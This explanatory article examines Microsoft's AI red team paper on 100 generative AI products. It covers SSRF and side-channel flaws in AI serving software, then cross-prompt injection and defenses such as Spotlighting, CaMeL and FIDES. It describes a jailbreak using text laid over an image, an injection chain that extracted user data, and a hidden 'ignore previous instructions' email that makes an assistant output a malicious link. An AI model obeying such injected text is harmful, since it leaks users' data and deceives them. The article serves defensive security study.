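# Blake Bullwinkel on old and new security risks in AI products, and why securing them is never finished

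## The paper and how Microsoft's red team describes an attack

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user who runs into a failure. Microsoft already had teams testing its software this way when it set up a separate AI Red Team in 2018. Many of the systems the group now tests contain a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

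Blake Bullwinkel is a researcher in that group. According to his author page on Microsoft's security blog (*Blake Bullwinkel posts*), he studies how generative AI models behave under attack. He co-wrote *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024), the team's earlier report on the Phi-3 family of small language models. It describes a "break-fix" cycle of repeatedly attacking a system, repairing what the attackers found and testing again. More recently he has worked on tampered-with models. He and his colleague Giorgio Severi presented a Microsoft scanner for finding backdoors (hidden behavior that a particular input sets off) in models whose weights anyone can download (The Hacker News, 2026).

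Bullwinkel's best-known work is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with 25 co-authors and published in January of that year. It draws eight lessons from the experience of Microsoft's red team. The first three advise testers to start from what a system can do and where people use it, to remember that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimized ones, and to distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. The next three advise them to automate what they can, to still involve people, and to expect harms such as offensive or biased output to be common but hard to measure. The last two are "LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones" and "The work of securing AI systems will never be complete." The lessons are the team's joint views, and the paper does not separate Bullwinkel's opinions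 from his colleagues'.

### What the team tested

By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 rounds of testing, which it calls operations, on more than 100 generative AI products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. A plugin is an add-on to another program, and copilot is Microsoft's name for an AI assistant. So about a quarter of the products were models more or less on their own, and the rest combined a model with other software. Testers with that workload will find many ordinary software faults whatever the model does, which may partly explain why they report that such faults matter.

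According to the technology news site DIGIT, Microsoft counted 67 operations by the team in 2024 alone. If the company counted the same way for the paper, most of the paper's 80-odd operations probably date from that year.

The team's focus changed over time. It began by testing for traditional security flaws and for evasion attacks on older machine-learning models, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In 2021 it still worked mainly on application security. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and Microsoft's AI-powered Bing Chat in February 2023, followed by products that connected LLMs to tools, databases and outside sources, or let them act on a user's behalf. Those connections gave attackers new ways in. The models could also produce hateful, violent or illegal material, and a growing share of the team's operations tested for that. Microsoft classes such output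 as a "responsible AI" harm, or a safety problem, and reserves the word "security" for problems like stolen data, leaked credentials and remote code execution, in which an outsider runs a program on someone else's machine. The team continued to test for both safety and security problems.

### The parts of an attack

Microsoft's red team attacks products as different as chatbots and video services, so it needs a common way to record what it finds. Bullwinkel and his colleagues use what they call a threat model ontology, which is in effect a form with five main fields. The table shows this form filled in for their first case study, an attack on a vision language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text.

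| Part | Meaning | In the vision-model case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete application under test | A vision language model |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The broad stages of the attack, the method at each stage, and the exact steps for repeating it | Reach the model through its programming interface, then get past its defenses by laying written instructions over an image and sending it in |
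| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Too little safety training |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The model produces illegal content |

The model usually refused when the testers typed a request for illegal content. It often complied when they put the request in the picture.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to withhold. The doctored image was both, and the paper calls it a jailbreak in the case's title but lists the technique as prompt injection. In a cross-prompt injection attack, which Microsoft shortens to XPIA, the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads for somebody else, such as an email it has to summarize. Other writers call this indirect prompt injection.

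The actor need not be hostile. One of the five case studies is about how a chatbot replies to a user in distress. Where it can, the team describes tactics and techniques using two public catalogues by the American nonprofit MITRE: ATT&CK, which covers attacks on computer systems generally, and ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI. This lets the team record old and new flaws in the same format.

The testers start planning with impact, although it is the last item on the form. They decide what damage would matter in a given product, then work backwards to the routes an attacker might take. The same LLM might help one customer write stories and another summarize patient records, and a failure would be worse in the second case.

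The team's diagram has one more box for mitigations, which are measures that make an attack harder or less damaging but may not rule it out. A single weakness may need several mitigations. The red team finds the weaknesses, and the teams responsible for each product have to fix them.

### Weak models and weak surroundings

Lesson 7 depends on where the weakness lies. (On the form, "system" means whatever is under test, which may be a bare model. Elsewhere in the paper it usually means a model together with the software around it.)

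Some weaknesses are in the model itself. LLMs often struggle to distinguish the developers' instructions from the data a product gives them to read, and prompt injection exploits this. A flaw of this kind tends to appear in every product that uses the model, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. It can also come with an ability that customers want, which developers won't weaken to fix the flaw. The team found that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, and noted that this may make them easier to jailbreak.

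Other weaknesses are in the software around the model and would exist without it. In its announcement of the paper, Microsoft lists common ones: out-of-date dependencies (outside software a product relies on), poor error handling, passwords left in source code, unchecked inputs and outputs, and insecure encryption of network traffic. The paper gives the example of an old copy of the video library FFmpeg that exposed an AI product to server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests, often to internal systems. Software engineers know how to fix such flaws, usually with an update. Side channels leak information through a system's behavior, such as the size of its encrypted messages. They are harder to classify because in an AI product that behavior may depend on the model as well as the network code.

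One of the team's operations combined old risks, which mostly lie around the model, with new ones, which mostly lie inside it. The testers first used prompt injections in low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text for training, to find out which internal Python functions a product had. They then used a cross-prompt injection to get a script that ran those functions. Finally, they executed the script and extracted private user data. The attack began because the model followed the injected instructions, but the damage depended on what the product let the model reach. The same model could have done much less harm in a product without those functions or that data.

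This is also why the team attacks whole products. Testers who attack only the model may find tricks that fail against the finished product, and they will miss flaws that a real attacker would use in the filters, databases and cloud services around the model.

Bullwinkel's later work further blurs the boundary between old and new risks. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post he co-wrote, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution through coding agents. The attacker plants the weakness in the model, but the resulting harm is one of the most familiar in software security.

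### What kind of evidence this is

The lessons are professional judgment, illustrated with cases the authors selected. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an earlier version for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2024) called them "qualitative insights."

The paper includes the breakdown of products and a chart of how many operations each year probed for safety and how many for security, but it doesn't count flaws by type. A reader cannot tell whether outdated libraries turned up in three products or in fifty, or whether they did more damage than prompt injection. The word "amplify" in lesson 7 implies a comparison, but the paper doesn't give the figures one would want for testing it, which are figures for similar products with and without an LLM. Only one of the five case studies, the FFmpeg one, concerns a traditional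 security flaw. The other four cover the doctored image, an automated phone-style scam, the distressed user, and gender bias in an image generator.

One good case is enough to show that a kind of flaw occurs in real AI products, so lesson 7 is well supported as a claim that both old and new flaws exist. Its claim about how much LLMs worsen the old flaws is an informed opinion. Lesson 8 is a forecast that no number of past operations could prove, so it has to be supported by an argument about why attackers will keep finding ways in.

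Because Microsoft's red team tests the company's own products, it gets access that outsiders mostly lack. It received the Phi-3 models, for instance, while they were still candidates for release. But Microsoft also decides what to publish, and the case studies identify products by kind and not by name, so nobody outside can repeat the tests. Admitting that the work of securing its products will never be finished is awkward for a vendor, which makes the admission more believable, but it also gives Microsoft a convenient defense when a product fails.

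Microsoft's red teaming had few outside checks at the time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave Microsoft credit for internal red teaming but not for external red teaming, because the company had not made clear whether outside experts had tested its models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has since announced an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, presents the alliance as a way to spot emerging risks and improve testing. But the universities are Microsoft's partners, and the alliance does not check the operations behind the red team's 2025 paper.

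There is also no common standard for judging the team's work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field with no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-team tests, where researchers worry that some of the testing is more for show than for protection. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current AI red teaming works.

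### How the press read it

The trade press drew nearly opposite headlines from the paper. InfoWorld's was *Secure AI? Dream on, says AI red team*. CRN, which covers the companies that sell and manage technology for others, interviewed Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the head of the red team and one of the paper's co-authors, and titled its article *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable*. Kumar's quoted remarks do not go as far as "solvable." He talked about the tools and frameworks that customers would now demand, and warned that traditional vulnerabilities "just don't disappear." The article also repeats the paper's point that securing AI systems is never complete.

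SecurityWeek's *AI Won't Take This Job* highlighted the paper's point that human testers are still needed. In *On Generative AI Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) thought the paper's eight lessons were more useful than the three takeaways in Microsoft's announcement. One of those takeaways turns lesson 8 into advice to practice defense in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that one failure does not expose the whole system.

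CRN's headline is the harder of the two to reconcile with the text. The workshop version of lesson 8 said that AI safety and security "will never be 'solved'," and the January version doesn't retract that, although it describes unfinished work instead of an unsolved problem. InfoWorld was right that the authors promise no end to the work, but "dream on" wrongly suggests that they consider the effort hopeless. They want developers to make AI systems "as difficult to break as possible," and they expect repeated testing and repair to make a real difference.

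## Old weaknesses in AI products: outdated components, forged requests and leaking traffic

The conventional failings in lesson 7, from outdated dependencies to weak packet encryption, are much older than generative AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute them to poor engineering practice. An outdated dependency may contain flaws that its makers have already fixed and publicly described. Poor error handling can reveal internal details of the system to outsiders, and a product that doesn't check its inputs may open a malicious file.

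The paper illustrates two of these weaknesses with an outdated video library and a leak from encrypted chatbot traffic. Public vulnerability records from 2025 and 2026 include cases of poor error handling and unchecked input in software that runs language models.

### A video file that makes a server send requests

The paper's fifth case study concerns an application that processed video with generative AI. The testers scanned the services behind it and found that it relied on an old version of FFmpeg. They prepared a malicious m3u8 file, sent it to the service and checked the responses for details of internal resources.

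A video library sends network requests because online video often arrives in short pieces. An m3u8 file is the playlist that lists where those pieces are. The entries can be web addresses, so a program that plays or converts the video has to fetch each piece from its address. When the program runs on a company's server, those requests come from inside the company's network, where other machines may accept them without a password because outsiders aren't supposed to get that far. The SSRF flaw the testers found is that an attacker who writes the playlist also chooses the addresses, and can use the server to reach machines that the attacker could not contact directly.

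This could give the attacker privileges that an ordinary user lacks. The paper describes the access to internal resources as potential and does not report what the testers reached.

The product's developers updated FFmpeg, which fixed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment from which it could not reach network resources. Isolation protects against similar flaws that nobody has found yet, since a playlist can't make FFmpeg send requests into the internal network if it has no network access. However, some other part of the product has to fetch any video that is online. Isolation also wouldn't protect the videos inside the environment if a different flaw let an attacker run code there.

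The attack did not require a weakness in a model. Kumar, the head of the red team, used the example in his CRN interview, saying that if a company leaves an old video library unpatched, "an adversary is not going to break in. She's going to log in." He was adapting a security saying that usually refers to stolen passwords. The FFmpeg attacker did not need a stolen password, so the saying fits only loosely, but it illustrates the paper's point that attackers prefer the easy route.

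### The same faults in software that serves models

vLLM is an open-source program that runs language models and answers requests to them. Users can send it images, audio or video along with text, and may give a web address from which vLLM fetches the file. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes what went wrong with this feature. vLLM did not adequately restrict which machines it would contact, so a user could supply an internal address and make the server send a request there. This was SSRF again, but the fault lay in vLLM's own code and not in an old library. The entry rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10. The developers' remedy, in version 0.11.0, was an option that restricts the domains from which vLLM will fetch media.

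GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) describes a way around this restriction. vLLM used different software libraries to interpret addresses, and the libraries read some addresses differently, so an attacker could write an address that passed the check but led to a forbidden machine. The developers changed the check in version 0.15.1, but NVD's *CVE-2026-25960*, a record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a similar mismatch between the new check and the code that sent the request. OSV's *SSRF Protection Bypass in vLLM* (2026) dates that flaw's publication to March 9, 2026, which made it the third advisory about the same feature in about five months. The developers fixed it in version 0.17.0.

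Cutting the server off from internal machines, as in the FFmpeg case, would have limited the damage whichever library misread the address. This is harder with vLLM because it often runs as one of many cooperating programs. According to OSV, the software that coordinates them can't easily distinguish requests vLLM makes for its own operation from those a malicious user has caused it to make.

Another vLLM flaw combined poor error handling with a faulty dependency. When a user sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory so that attackers don't know where to find it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, published in February 2026, the leaked address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit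 a memory error in a JPEG 2000 image decoder to run commands on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) rates the combination 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists it as exploitable without an account on the system.

Corgea's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing*, a repost of the maintainers' advisory, traces the faulty decoder to a copy of FFmpeg 5.1 bundled inside OpenCV, the image-processing library that vLLM used to open videos. An operator who updated the server's own FFmpeg could therefore still have been running the faulty copy. vLLM's developers fixed the problem in version 0.14.1.

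### What encrypted traffic gives away

The paper's other example is a side channel that Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found in products including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot (*What Was Your Prompt?*, 2024). Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user can start reading. The service encrypts each message with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS hides a message's content but reveals its length, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a fixed amount.

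Someone who can watch the network, such as an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi, can subtract the fixed amount to get the number of characters in each token. *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, by the internet company Cloudflare, gives an example in which a packet of length 95 carried "Port" and the next, of length 93, carried "ug", the first two tokens of "Portugal." The encryption worked as designed, so "insecure packet encryption," the nearest item on the paper's list, doesn't quite describe the fault.

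Lengths alone leave many possibilities. For example, two missing nouns in a sentence, one of four letters and one of five, can be filled in nearly 800,000 ways. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained language models on GPT-4's replies to guess likely sentences from sequences of lengths, using each guessed sentence as context for the next. This was easier because chatbots reuse stock phrases, especially at the start of a reply.

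In a test on 10,000 replies, the attack reconstructed 27% of the opening segments (roughly the first sentence) almost exactly and got the topic right for 53%. For whole replies, the figures were 9% and 38%. The paper's abstract gives 27% and 53% as shares of "responses," although they apply only to opening segments. Weiss and colleagues had reported 29% and 55% in a preprint, and Cloudflare quoted those figures. The topic test was also generous, since it counted a guess about alcohol and sleep patterns as a success when the real sentence was about alcohol and liver function.

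On captured traffic, the attack found the topic of the opening segment in 53% of cases on OpenAI's GPT marketplace, but in 18% on its programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs. The side channel let an attacker "accurately reconstruct" encrypted replies, as Bullwinkel and colleagues write, but only a minority of them.

The simplest remedy is padding. Cloudflare added a field of random text to each message so that the message's length no longer revealed the token's length. Services can also send tokens in groups or send the reply only when it is complete, but both make users wait. Most of the vendors that Weiss and colleagues contacted in February 2024 patched their systems within a month. Four vendors, including Anthropic, did not respond to six weeks of messages. Cloudflare found that the attack's accuracy "varied immensely" in its own tests, and saw no sign that criminals had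 used it.

These repairs left gaps. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defenses in only one. OpenAI, for instance, padded the traffic of its web chatbot but not of its API. Most companies that build on someone else's model can't add padding, because that requires changing how the provider streams text. Zhang and colleagues also built an attack that tries to recover the user's prompt as well as the reply. The attacker first uses the application as an ordinary customer and records the traffic that different conversations produce. A language model then drafts text to fit the victim's traffic, and a second model repeatedly revises the draft. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation, averaged across measures ranging from matching characters to matching meaning.

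Microsoft researchers reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, without reconstructing any text. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question on that topic, each version 100 times per model, mixed in more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

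For 17 of the models, they estimate that if one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations without a false alarm. Some services that sent several tokens at a time were still vulnerable. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the estimate is a projection. They used fewer than 12,000 background questions per model, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 comes to about one question, and they tested only one topic.

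OpenAI and xAI fixed their services in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the research, calls this an "industry-wide response." The technical paper calls the responses "mixed," because other providers declined to act or never answered.

Padding again reduced the leak but did not stop it. On GPT-4o mini, as hosted by Microsoft, it lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect separation. Even a drop this small matters when the topic is rare. For models that scored in the low 90s without padding, an eavesdropper who tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations would have been wrong about 98 of every 100 conversations they flagged. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or mostly agree, but warn that better attacks could change this. Sending fake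 packets among the real ones lowered scores about as much as padding did, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

### Two meanings of "amplify"

In Lesson 7, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that AI products make old flaws worse because they now connect LLMs to other software. They add that the higher privileges of such systems increase the damage an attack can do.

Their FFmpeg case supports only the weaker claim. Any website that converted its users' videos with the same outdated library could have had the same vulnerability, and the attack would have worked the same way without an AI model. Video-sharing sites have as much reason to accept files from strangers as AI products that analyze video.

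The decoder flaw in vLLM is better evidence that AI products make old weaknesses worse. The flaw was of an old kind, but GitLab notes that it affected only deployments serving a video model. A server that handles only text doesn't need to decode video. Once its operator adds a model that accepts video, strangers can send files to a large body of media code in which people have been finding memory errors for years.

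vLLM's SSRF flaws are a mixed case. OSV even describes the risk as "significantly amplified," but it is talking about clusters, in which many programs communicate over an internal network. An attacker there might make vLLM send false load figures to a management service, which could then add or remove capacity wrongly, or even shut the system down. The extra damage comes from the trust between machines, and ordinary web services that run in clusters have the same problem. AI did contribute the reason for fetching the files, since users wanted to show the model pictures and videos.

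The side channel supports the stronger claim better than any of the other cases. Attacks based on message length are old. Weiss and colleagues trace them back to a 2012 attack on compressed web traffic, and cite a 2019 attack that inferred people's search queries from the timing of the packets autocomplete sent as they typed. A streaming chatbot gives an eavesdropper far more to work with, because it produces a long series of measurements from predictable prose, often on private subjects. The eavesdropper can also use language models to decode those measurements. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the attack exploited no weakness in the underlying model, and they are right that retraining the model would not have fixed it. But the leak still depends on models writing one token at a time and on users not wanting to wait for the full response.

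These cases don't support the part of the claim about privileges. The FFmpeg attacker would have benefited from the server's position in the network, not from any power the developers had given to a model, and an eavesdropper needs no privileges on the system. Evidence for that part of the claim has to come from attacks in which an outsider gets the model to misuse its access, usually by prompt injection.

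## Cross-prompt injection: how it works and how far defenses go

The paper's main example of such an attack is an assistant that summarizes a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to "ignore previous instructions" and output a malicious link. The user later asks for a summary of new mail and gets one with the link in it. Clicking the link could give the scammer data or install malware. The scammer needs only the user's email address, not access to the assistant or the account.

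The product produces the summary by joining the developers' instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one prompt, which the model receives as a single stream of tokens. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are just more tokens, and training has made the model likely to follow anything that looks like an instruction. The user may not notice the scammer's instructions, since the scammer can write them in white on a white background or use invisible characters.

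An attack doesn't have to look harmful either. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is an ordinary instruction from the account's owner but an attack if it comes from a stranger. They also describe "accidental" injections, in which a model acts on a sentence meant for a human reader.

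Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues say these products are often susceptible to cross-prompt injection. An attacker only has to get a document into the collection, perhaps by sharing a file, and word it so that the search will pick it. The user never opens the document and may not know it exists. The search may also add the user's confidential files to the same prompt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, describe similar exposure in agents that read emails, documents and code.

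### What a hijacked assistant can do

Bullwinkel and colleagues say developers of such products should assume that a model that receives untrusted input can output anything. If the input also includes private information, they should assume the model can output that too. The paper bases this on "fundamental limitations of language models" and cites a theorem about adversarial prompts that it uses again in lesson 8.

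The rule ignores how often attacks succeed, so it directs attention to what the product lets the model see and do. For the email assistant, the worst outcomes are roughly these:

| | The assistant has no way to send data out | The assistant has a way to send data out |
|---|---|---|
| **It reads only the scammer's message** | A false summary, or advice that suits the scammer | Phishing messages to colleagues in the user's name |
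| **It also reads private mail** | Private details in the wrong summary, which only the user sees | Private details in the scammer's hands |

Injected text can make a model leak data through channels that developers can easily overlook. Microsoft listed several in July 2025 in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The text can make the model output an image whose web address belongs to the attacker and contains the stolen data in encoded form. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. A link works the same way, but the user has to click it. An agent that can write to a public code repository can publish the data there. Even whether the model calls a tool can leak one bit, if the attacker can see the effect.

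*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user. Microsoft's red team has used indirect injections in a variety of operations. The harm from these attacks grows with the access that developers gave the model, so the attacks support lesson 7's claim about privileges, unlike the FFmpeg and eavesdropping cases.

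### Helping the model resist

Unlike the known flaw in FFmpeg, cross-prompt injection can't be fixed by an update, so Microsoft uses several layers of defense. These try to prevent injections, detect them and limit the damage from those that succeed. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular outcome by design. Most defenses that act on the model or its input are probabilistic.

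Spotlighting is the best known of Microsoft's preventive methods. Three of its six inventors, including Hines, later co-wrote the red-team paper. The method marks untrusted text and tells the model never to obey instructions inside it. The simplest version puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between the words, so that "In this manner" becomes "In^this^manner." Encoding converts the whole text into a format such as base64, which capable models can read even though it looks like gibberish to people.

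Hines and colleagues tested these versions on 1,000 documents, each containing a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, datamarking cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 performed much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. The choice of code also matters, because if the product applies a simple letter-substitution cipher, an attacker can send text that the cipher turns into a readable attack.

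The planted instructions were variations on one simple attack, and nobody had adapted them to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attacks on Spotlighting succeeded about 1% of the time in fixed tests, but over 95% of the time when attackers adapted.

Google's experience suggests one reason marking is fragile. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes Spotlighting's effect mainly to the marks breaking up the tokens of attack phrases. If so, the marks disrupt particular wordings more than they help the model separate instructions from untrusted text.

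Hines and colleagues do not claim the method is perfectly secure. They compare it to old telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same wire as callers' voices but at different frequencies. This prevented accidental interference, but people who imitated the tones could still make free long-distance calls. The lasting fix was to send control signals over a separate network. Hines and colleagues would like a similarly separate channel for instructions to language models, but saw no straightforward way to build one with the usual designs.

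Developers can also train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The developers' instructions come first, then the user's, then any in a document or a tool's output. Bullwinkel and colleagues name this as a likely part of better defenses. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the second score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in 35 indirect injections succeeded.

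To detect injections, Microsoft offers Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. It needs continual updates as new attacks appear. Microsoft researchers have also built TaskTracker, which looks for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity instead of its text. A list of forbidden phrases would be much weaker, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways, as David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

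Models have become much harder to hijack over the past year. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5 gave a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for the previous model. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark.

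Results depend heavily on the environment in which the model works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In November 2026, the security company PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark still recorded successful attacks on leading models from every provider in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells help with such risks, so it has a reason to look for dramatic results, but its tasks are closer than a request for a summary to what companies want agents to do.

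Even a 2% rate matters for email attacks, because email costs almost nothing to send. If that rate held outside the test, a scammer who sent 15 versions of an attack to each of 1,000 users would succeed against about 20 of them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Microsoft doesn't expect to stop every injection, so its last layer of defense limits what a successful one can do. Administrators can block Copilot from accessing sensitive files. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route and similar ones, including certain untrusted links. Some actions also need the user's approval. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. This protection weakens when people see too many approval requests and stop reading them.

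Two research designs from 2025 try to let an agent act without asking the user so often. CaMeL, by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, splits the work between two models. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a short Python program that fetches the emails, has them summarized and sends the result. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the steps. A scammer's text in one of the emails can spoil the summary but cannot add a step that sends the user's mail elsewhere.

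The scammer could still do harm by changing a value the program uses, such as an address it takes from an email. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy written in ordinary code and allows or blocks the call.

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may see it. (Mark Russinovich, one of its designers, also co-authored the red-team paper.) When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the email on unread, or have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether it contains a meeting request. If the main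 model reads the untrusted text, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as sending mail to an outside address.

With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, but the policies check labels rather than wording, so an attacker can't get past them just by rephrasing. The policies don't protect the content of the output, so one email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

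The protection reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. With no attacks, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of its tasks across AgentDojo's four settings, while FIDES completed 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasize the comparison with an ordinary agent under the same kind of policies, which FIDES outperformed by about eight percentage points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, that advantage doubled.

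Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that it completed 18 of 48 with the policy checks on. Both of these later papers present rival systems, which completed about twice as many tasks, so the comparisons may be biased against CaMeL. Still, their results are similar. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in performance as modest compared with the gain in security and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing code and planning.

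An attack success rate of zero may mean very little. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded only 4.3% of the time without any defense. A defense called a tool filter, which removes any tool the agent seems not to need, reduced that rate to zero, but it also reduced completed tasks from 86.6% to 25%.

Newer designs may offer a better tradeoff between security and usefulness. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the computer. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the system reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7% and barely changed the number of tasks completed when there was no attack. Under attack, however, the protected agent completed 37.1% of the users' tasks, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent.

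Deterministic checks also have ordinary software bugs. One of the defenses in *The Same Zero* looked for the target of an action in fields with names such as "recipient" and "email." The fields in the benchmark's email tool were named "recipients," "cc" and "bcc," so the check missed them.

### Will prompt injections go the way of buffer overflows?

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect today's prompt injections to become like "the buffer overflows of the early 2000s." Buffer overflows still occur, but layered defenses and more secure design have made them much less dangerous.

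A buffer overflow happens when a program copies input into a fixed block of memory that is too small to hold it. The excess overwrites nearby memory, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker can put machine code in the input and change that address to point to the code, so the computer runs the attacker's data as a program.

Engineers responded partly by separating code from data. With data execution prevention, the operating system marks areas of memory as data, and the processor refuses to run anything stored there. Other protections make the attack less reliable. One is a stack canary, a secret value placed next to the stored address. If an overflow has changed it, the program stops. Another is the random memory layout that vLLM's leaked address undermined. None of these measures corrects the programming mistake. vLLM's image decoder had a memory error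 in 2026, so the description "not eliminated" is certainly right.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models lack the separation between instructions and data that such repairs depend on. He mainly discusses SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database, but he groups buffer overflows with it. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'." Marking, training and detection are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will never mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

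This is a strong reason to doubt that the model itself can be fixed. But the processor and operating system enforce data execution prevention from outside a vulnerable program, and CaMeL and FIDES similarly put the protection in software around the language model. The model may still be unable to distinguish an email from a command, but that software prevents the email from determining which action the system takes.

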